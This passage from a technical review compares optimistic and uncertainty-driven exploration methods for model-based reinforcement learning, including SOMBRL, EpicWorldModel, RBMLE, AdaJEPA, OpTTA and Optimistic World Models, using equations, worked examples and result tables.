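An exploration bonus can damage a pretrained value function even when the agent has a learned model. McInroe and colleagues tested RND with model-based agents, and large bonuses still erased what the agents had learned offline. The deep versions of SOMBRL also train their value functions on the bonus, so they would face the same risk if they started from an offline dataset. The SOMBRL experiments could not show this because the agents started from random weights and had no offline learning to lose.

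The damage can be avoided by keeping the bonus out of that value function. The planner would add uncertainty to each simulated step and finish with a value trained on the task reward alone:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=0}^{H-1}\gamma^i\big(\hat R(s_i,a_i) + \lambda\,\|\sigma(s_i,a_i)\|\big) + \gamma^H\,\hat V_{\text{task}}(s_H)$$

As with FOWM's penalty, an operator could change $\lambda$ without retraining. However, the planner counts uncertainty only within its horizon, so if the horizon is five steps and the unfamiliar stride begins six steps away, the stride adds nothing to the score. The final value may also be wrong for the states the planner explores, as with TD-MPC2.

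A second value function, trained only on the uncertainty, would let the planner account for uncertainty beyond its horizon without changing the first value function. Plan2Explore (Sekar et al., 2020) showed that an agent can learn such a function entirely from rollouts simulated in its model. The agent explores from camera images with no task reward. Five small networks predict the compressed next image, and their disagreement serves as the reward in simulated rollouts, which train an exploration policy and value function. The agent receives a task only after this exploration, and then trains a separate policy and value function in the same model. After 1,000 episodes of exploration and 100 to 150 with rewards, it performed about as well as a Dreamer agent that had received rewards throughout. A version that could plan only one step beyond its recorded states did worse, which supports planning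 further ahead.

In fine-tuning, an agent could train this second value function before its first real step, using rollouts that start from the offline data. This function would then identify which recorded states lead toward unfamiliar ones. *MaxInfoRL* includes a simple method in which the agent usually acts on the task values and occasionally on the exploration values, but this requires training both value functions.

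Pretraining would also interfere with how SOMBRL sets $\lambda$. The MBPO and Dreamer versions use a rule from *MaxInfoRL* that raises $\lambda$ when the policy chooses less uncertain actions than a slowly updated copy of itself. At the start of fine-tuning the policy and its copy are the same, so $\lambda$ stays close to its starting value. A sensible value depends on the scale of the rewards and on how many real steps remain, and the rule uses neither. The schedule for the car, which ended exploration halfway through the budget, suits a fixed number of real steps better, although it had to be found by trial and error.

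### EpicWorldModel: uncertainty about what is hidden

*EpicWorldModel* (Feng, Ost and colleagues, 2026) starts from a pretrained model and adds uncertainty to the planning score, but the uncertainty has a different source. Its example is a robot that has to reach a fridge outside its field of view. A model that predicts a single future will place the fridge wherever it usually stood in the training data. The paper's model generates each predicted future from random noise, so the fridge is on the left in some futures and on the right in others.

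The planner uses the cross-entropy method on sequences of 25 actions. It simulates $N$ futures for each sequence $c$ and minimises

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\hat z_i(c) - z_{\text{goal}}\|^2 \;-\; \beta\,\mathcal{U}(c)$$

where $\hat z_i$ is the compressed image at the end of the $i$-th future, $z_{\text{goal}}$ is the compressed image of the goal, and $\mathcal{U}$ is the variance across the futures. The planner rescales both terms so that they are comparable between candidates. Turning toward an unseen corner of the kitchen gives varied futures and therefore a large $\mathcal{U}$.

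They trained the model on 500 human demonstrations of kitchen navigation and grouped the test episodes by how much of the goal the robot could see at the start:

| Share of the goal visible | Single-future model | Many futures, β = 0 | Many futures, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50% | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | **5 of 6** |
| 50–80% | 2 of 7 | 5 of 7 | **6 of 7** |
| 80–95% | 1 of 4 | **2 of 4** | 1 of 4 |
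| 95% or more | 10 of 22 | **21 of 22** | 19 of 22 |
| All | 13 of 39 | 29 of 39 | **31 of 39** |

The bonus helped when the goal was hidden but not when it was visible. With six episodes, a rise from 1 success to 5 would occur by chance about 8% of the time, and Feng, Ost and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. Most of the overall improvement came from predicting many futures, not from the bonus. The pattern was similar in a large maze, where the success rate was about 64% with a single predicted future, 76.5% with many futures and no bonus, and 83.5% with many futures and a bonus. On a harder maze with a four-legged robot, the method only matched competing methods.

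This variance does not measure a lack of data. Many more demonstrations would leave the fridge just as hard to locate in a new kitchen, because kitchens differ. With that much data, the members of an ensemble would all predict that the fridge could be on either side. Their disagreement would be near zero, so SOMBRL would give the robot almost no bonus for looking. Conversely, if no demonstration included a lunge, EpicWorldModel might predict much the same wrong outcome from every noise sample, and the low variance would not encourage exploration.

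The variance also includes randomness that exploration cannot reduce. A robot can find out where the fridge is by looking into the corner, but exploring won't make an icy floor predictable. Training several such models would make it possible to separate this randomness from uncertainty due to limited data, as Chua and colleagues do. During fine-tuning, only the disagreement between models shows which real transitions would improve them. EpicWorldModel never updates its model after pretraining, so what the robot discovers in a kitchen helps it only while the discovery remains in the last three input frames.

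## OpTTA: making the model itself optimistic while planning

SOMBRL's bonus works only if the networks in its ensemble disagree about actions missing from the data, and they may not after training on a narrow dataset. *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction* (Mete, Kalathil and Kumar, 2026) introduces OpTTA (optimistic test-time adaptation), which uses no uncertainty estimate. OpTTA starts from a model pretrained offline and keeps updating it while the agent acts. Part of each update changes the model's parameters so that the plans under consideration appear to end closer to the goal. Real transitions then correct the predictions that were too favourable.

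### What prediction error leaves uncorrected

Suppose a robot has to turn a block and can push it on a flat side or at a corner. A side push turns the block by 2 degrees, and the model predicts this correctly. A corner push would turn it by 10 degrees, but the model predicts 1. The planner therefore always chooses side pushes. The model's prediction error on these pushes is zero, so its prediction for corner pushes stays at 1 degree. An overestimate would not last, because the planner would try the push.

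Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, studied a controller that repeatedly fits the most likely model from a finite set and applies the policy that goes with it. They proved that the estimates converge to a model that matches the real system under that policy, though the model can still be wrong about every other action.

The remaining errors all lean the same way. Call the limiting model $\theta^*$, its best policy $\pi^*$ and the real system $p$, and let $J^*$ be the best long-run average reward in a given system. The model and the real system agree under $\pi^*$, so

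$$J^*(\theta^*) = J(\theta^*,\pi^*) = J(p,\pi^*) \le J^*(p)$$

The fitted model can therefore underestimate the best achievable reward, but it can't overestimate it.

### Reward-biased maximum likelihood

Kumar and Becker (1982), in *A new family of optimal adaptive controllers for Markov chains*, counteracted this lean with an opposite one. Their method, now called reward-biased maximum likelihood estimation (RBMLE), gives extra credit to models that promise a high reward. In its simplest form it picks

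$$\theta_t = \arg\max_\theta \Big\{ \alpha(t)\, J^*(\theta) + \sum_{\text{data}} \log p_\theta(s'\mid s,a) \Big\}$$

and then follows the best policy for that model. The weight $\alpha(t)$ has to grow without limit, or a few unlucky results could rule out a good action for ever. It also has to grow more slowly than the number of observations $t$, or the bias would overrule what the agent has seen many times. Under these conditions the controller's long-run average reward equals what it could earn if it knew the system from the start.

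For example, a gambler has pulled arm A of a slot machine 100 times and won 50 times, and has pulled arm B 5 times and won twice. B really wins 70% of the time. For each arm, take the win probability that maximises $\alpha$ times that probability minus the resulting loss in log-likelihood:

| | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain estimate | **0.50** | 0.40 |
| Biased estimate, α = 5 | 0.51 | **0.63** |
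| Score, α = 5 | 2.53 | **2.61** |
| Score, α = 1 | **0.50** | 0.42 |

With plain estimates, the gambler pulls A forever. With a weight of 5, the gambler tries B, because an estimate based on five results shifts much more easily than one based on a hundred. RBMLE gets this effect without computing a confidence interval. An upper-confidence-bound method picks the most favourable model within a fixed distance of the data, whereas RBMLE subtracts a penalty for that distance.

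Mete, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the total regret of a version for problems with finitely many states grows only with the logarithm of time. Their weight is $\alpha(t) = a \log(t^b |X|^2 |U|)$ for $|X|$ states and $|U|$ actions, with $b > 2$ and

$$a > \frac{|X|^3\,|U|}{2\,p_{\min}\,\Delta_{\min}}$$

Here $p_{\min}$ is a lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities, and $\Delta_{\min}$ is the gap between the best policy and the second best. With 10 states, 2 actions and both quantities equal to 0.1, $a$ has to exceed 100,000. An agent also doesn't know $\Delta_{\min}$ in advance, so the theorem is of little use for choosing a weight for a robot.

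### AdaJEPA: updating on prediction error alone

OpTTA modifies an earlier method for a family of models called joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). A JEPA compresses each camera image into a latent state and learns to predict the next latent state from an action. Training needs recorded images and actions but no rewards. When the agent acts, it receives an image of the goal, and the planner looks for actions $a$ that minimise

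$$J(a,\theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{H} w_k\, \|\hat z_{t+k} - z_g\|^2$$

where $\hat z_{t+k}$ is a predicted latent state, $z_g$ is the latent state of the goal image, and the weights $w_k$ set how much each step counts.

Developers usually freeze such a model after pretraining, but *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou et al., 2026) updates it during the task. After each executed action, the agent takes one gradient step to reduce the prediction error on its five most recent transitions. By default, this step changes only the last layers of the encoder and the predictor, and the agent restores the pretrained weights at the start of the next episode.

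The gains were largest where offline data were scarce. In one test, an agent had to push a block to a target position. A model pretrained on 1,000 recordings of one block shape succeeded with that shape 28.1% of the time when frozen and 60.8% with updates. A frozen model with 16 times as many recordings reached 43.5%. Each update took at most 0.03 seconds. But AdaJEPA learns only from actions the planner chose, so it can't correct the prediction for the corner push.

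### One cycle of OpTTA

OpTTA keeps AdaJEPA's procedure and adds the planner's own cost to the loss:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{pred}} + \alpha_k\, \mathcal L_{\text{plan}}, \qquad \mathcal L_{\text{plan}} = \frac1M \sum_{m=1}^{M} J\big(a^{(m)},\theta\big)$$

In ordinary planning, the model stays fixed and the search changes the actions. In $\mathcal L_{\text{plan}}$, the $M$ candidate action sequences stay fixed and the gradient changes the model. A cycle runs as follows:

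1. Plan. The cross-entropy method refines 200 candidate sequences over ten rounds. Each sequence has five blocks of five environment steps.
2. Execute the first block, observe the new image and store the transition. Stop if the agent has reached the goal.
3. Adapt. Compute $\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}$ on the five most recent transitions and $\mathcal L_{\text{plan}}$ on the 200 candidates from the last round of the search. Then take one gradient step on the sum.
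4. Replan from the new image with the updated model, up to 30 times in all.

In the block example, the planning loss raises the predicted turn for every candidate push. The stored transitions contain side pushes, so the prediction loss pulls their predicted turn back to 2 degrees. They contain no corner pushes, so the predicted turn for a corner push can rise from 1 degree. Once it passes 2, the planner tries a corner push, the block turns by 10 degrees, and the prediction loss moves the model toward the real result. If the corner push had failed, the same loss would have lowered the prediction again, and the attempt would have used five steps.

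This works only if the candidates include corner pushes or if a change in one prediction carries over to others. The candidates from the last round are mostly variations on the plan the search is about to choose, so the optimism applies mainly to plans the agent already favours.

The optimism weight $\alpha_k$ depends on the sizes of the two gradients at replanning step $k$:

$$\alpha_k = \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{30}}\;\frac{\|\nabla \mathcal L_{\text{pred}}\|}{\|\nabla \mathcal L_{\text{plan}}\| + \varepsilon}$$

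The constant $\varepsilon$ only prevents division by zero. If the prediction gradient has size 0.2 and the planning gradient size 4, then at $k = 15$ and $\rho = 1$ the weight is 0.035. The weighted planning gradient is then about 71% as large as the prediction gradient. The planning term has no effect at $k = 0$, and at the last step the two gradients are nearly equal in size. Mete and colleagues used $\rho = 1$ everywhere.

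The optimism mostly keeps working when the planner repeats familiar pushes, which is when it is needed. The model predicts those pushes well, so the prediction gradient shrinks to almost nothing, and under this rule the optimism gradient shrinks with it. But the agent restarts Adam, a standard optimiser, before every update, and Adam's first step moves each parameter by about the learning rate whatever the size of the gradient, so only the ratio between the two gradients matters.

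OpTTA differs from RBMLE, the 1982 method, in two ways. First, RBMLE weighs its bias against all the data, while OpTTA weighs it against five transitions. The offline dataset enters only through the starting weights, so the loss has no term to preserve even predictions that thousands of recordings support. Keeping the update small and returning to the pretrained weights limit how much those predictions change. Second, OpTTA's bias grows relative to the evidence during a task, while RBMLE requires its share to shrink. This difference may matter little, because RBMLE's requirement concerns the long run and OpTTA makes at most 30 updates.

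### Results on shifted tasks

Mete and colleagues tested three publicly available pretrained models:

- LeWM, from Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, learns its encoder and predictor together from pixels.
- DINO-WM, from Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, uses a frozen image encoder pretrained on other images.
- The third, from Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, has an encoder trained to produce nearly straight latent paths, so that the straight-line distance to the goal is a better guide to how far away it is.

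They then changed the conditions. Seven visual corruptions blurred, darkened or otherwise distorted the images. Other tests changed an object's colour or shape, or the mass and damping of an agent in a maze. In PushT the agent pushes a T-shaped block, in PushObj it pushes other shapes, in Reacher a two-jointed arm takes up a target position, and in TwoRoom a dot passes through a door. These are the success rates after 30 replans when only the predictor adapts:

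| Task and change | Model | Frozen | AdaJEPA | OpTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT, corrupted images | LeWM | 58.5 | 62.4 | **68.5** |
| PushT, corrupted images | Straightened | 47.8 | 58.3 | **74.0** |
| PushT, corrupted images | DINO-WM | 45.3 | 57.1 | **58.8** |
| Reacher, corrupted images | LeWM | 52.8 | 60.3 | **70.8** |
| TwoRoom, corrupted images | LeWM | **61.0** | 57.6 | 57.2 |
| PushT, new colours | Straightened | 38.1 | 40.8 | **55.2** |
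| PushObj, new shapes | Straightened | 34.7 | 55.2 | **58.3** |
| Maze, new mass or damping | Straightened | 85.6 | 87.6 | **89.2** |

Across the eight settings, OpTTA improved on the frozen model by 13.5 points on average, and AdaJEPA by 6.9. Seven of these settings also have a version in which the encoder adapts too, where OpTTA gained 13.5 points and AdaJEPA 7.5. Counting both versions, OpTTA beat AdaJEPA in 14 of the paper's 15 shifted settings. Its advantage over AdaJEPA was about 16 points for the straightened model on corrupted PushT images, but under 2 for DINO-WM on the same task and 3 on new shapes.

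The straightened model also improved on ordinary PushT, without any shift, from 68.4% when frozen to 81.6% with AdaJEPA and 91.6% with OpTTA. The updates therefore do more than repair the effects of a shift.

On TwoRoom, both kinds of updating did worse than leaving the model frozen, even without corrupted images. In that setting, the frozen model reached 93.6%, AdaJEPA 93.2% and OpTTA 91.2%. Mete and colleagues do not identify the cause. Maes and colleagues had already found LeWM weaker than its rivals on TwoRoom, and suggest that the recordings are too uniform for its training method. Adam's fixed step size may add to the problem, since it keeps changing the weights of a model that is already accurate.

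Optimism also can't fix an encoder that represents the scene wrongly. With a red block in PushT, OpTTA raised success only from 16% to 18%. Wang and colleagues, who saw small gains with the same colour change in AdaJEPA, think the model uses colour to tell the movable block from the fixed target.

The extra loss adds little time for small models. Each replan with LeWM took 163 milliseconds with OpTTA and 141 with AdaJEPA. With DINO-WM, whose latent states are much larger, the time rose from 3.0 to 5.2 seconds, or to 3.3 seconds when the planning loss used only the 30 best candidates.

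### Which parts of the method matter

Two test tasks, both with darkened images, show the effect of individual choices. Each figure averages three seeds of 50 episodes:

| Version | PushT, straightened model | Reacher, LeWM |
|---|---|---|
| AdaJEPA, last predictor block | 44.7 | 70.7 |
| AdaJEPA, first predictor block | 68.7 | 67.3 |
| OpTTA, last predictor block | 76.0 | 75.3 |
| OpTTA without the gradual increase | **79.3** | **78.0** |
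| OpTTA, best candidate only | 58.7 | 65.3 |
| Reversed sign, ρ = −0.1 | 32.7 | 60.7 |

With the sign reversed, the updates train the model to predict that plans end further from the goal. Even at a tenth of the usual strength, this lowered success on PushT to 32.7%, compared with 44.7% for AdaJEPA. Mete and colleagues conclude that the gains come from optimism. The result confirms that the direction of the bias matters, but it is weak evidence about FOWM's kind of pessimism. FOWM lowers the score of uncertain plans, whereas the reversed loss makes every candidate look worse, familiar or not.

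The 44.7% is also a weak baseline, because AdaJEPA reached 68.7% on the same task when it adapted the predictor's first block instead of its last. That cuts OpTTA's lead from 31 points to 7. OpTTA was much less sensitive to the choice of block, which is a practical advantage for an operator who can't try both.

Using only the best candidate in the planning loss gave OpTTA's worst results. This fits the block example, because using a single plan raises the predictions only for the actions already chosen.

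Mete and colleagues also checked where the model became more accurate. OpTTA did not consistently predict the agent's own transitions better than AdaJEPA did. On Reacher, it better predicted a successful trajectory that the agent had never generated, as expected from the theory. On PushT, the two methods did about equally well at this, so it is less clear why OpTTA outperformed AdaJEPA there.

### Goals instead of rewards

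OpTTA is one of the few methods here that combine offline pretraining, real interaction and optimistic planning, and it helped under conditions missing from the training data. Those conditions differ from the ones that make fine-tuning hard for the stumbling robot, because the unfamiliar parts are the lighting, objects and physics. The behaviour is often familiar, since the PushT recordings come from an expert. In the accuracy check on Reacher and PushT, the start and goal come from one recorded trajectory, so the controller that collected it could already get from one to the other.

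The goal image also shows the agent where to go, whereas a robot that has only ever stumbled has no picture of a full stride and has to discover that striding earns more reward. And the agent discards its updates after each task, which lasts at most 150 environment steps, so the experiments can't show whether accumulating optimistic updates over 50,000 steps would improve the model or distort it.

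A version of OpTTA for rewards would replace the distance to the goal with a predicted return, probably ending in a learned value. If that value were too high for some final state, the planning loss would train the model to predict that the robot arrives there. OpTTA avoids this risk because a distance can't fall below zero, which limits how low the planning loss can go, whereas a learned value can be overestimated without limit.

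### Optimistic World Models

Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, published a reward-based version eight months before OpTTA. It adds one loss to agents such as DreamerV3 and STORM, which learn a model and train a policy on simulated rollouts:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{opt}} = -\alpha \sum_{\ell} A_\ell \log p(s_{\ell+1}\mid s_\ell,a_\ell) \;-\; \eta \sum_\ell \mathcal H\big(p(\cdot\mid s_\ell,a_\ell)\big)$$

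The advantage $A_\ell$ measures how much better the simulated outcome is than the value function predicted. The entropy $\mathcal H$ keeps the predictions varied. The formula matches the standard rule for improving a policy, except that the next state replaces the action.

Suppose the model gives a lunge an 80% chance of a fall and a 20% chance of a stride worth 10 more than the fall. The stride has an advantage of 8 and the fall −2, so the loss raises the probability of the stride. The usual training on real transitions counteracts this if the agent's data contain failed lunges. Unlike OpTTA, this method trains on all the stored data, so it is closer to the original RBMLE.

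The loss can only reinforce outcomes that the model generates. If every recorded lunge ended in a fall, the model may give a stride almost no probability, so simulated rollouts will rarely contain one. The entropy term helps somewhat. The weights also have to stay small: the agent used $\alpha = 0.0001$, and performance on a pole-balancing task was poor at 0.1. A constant weight violates RBMLE's requirement that the bias fade relative to the data, and Mete and colleagues call their choice perhaps too simplistic.

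On 26 Atari games with about two hours of play each, the optimistic DreamerV3 averaged 153% of the human score and the original 97%. Two games account for almost all of the difference:

| Game | DreamerV3, mean | Optimistic, mean | DreamerV3, median | Optimistic, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krull | 8,320 | **16,816** | **8,955** | 7,215 |
| Up N Down | 24,954 | **91,717** | 14,185 | **51,325** |
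| Private Eye | 894 | **1,676** | 100 | 100 |

Without Krull and Up N Down, the averages are 70% and 72%. In Krull, a few very high scores raised the mean while the median fell. The gain in Up N Down is more reliable, but rewards are frequent there, so it didn't come from finding a rare one. STORM improved from 76% to 81%.

The clearest evidence of better exploration comes from simulated control tasks with rare rewards. OpTTA raised the score for swinging up a two-link pendulum from 8 to 35 when the agent received the joint positions, and from 14 to 39 when it received camera images. These scores are still very low on a scale that runs to 1,000. On most other control tasks, the agents with and without OpTTA performed alike. OpTTA made training take 20% longer with DreamerV3 and 5% longer with STORM.

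All these agents learned online, without starting from an offline dataset. During offline training, an agent can't test favourable predictions, so an optimistic model would teach the policy to rely on strides that may not be possible. The optimism loss would probably have to stay off until the first real step, so the policy would start fine-tuning from a model without the optimistic bias.
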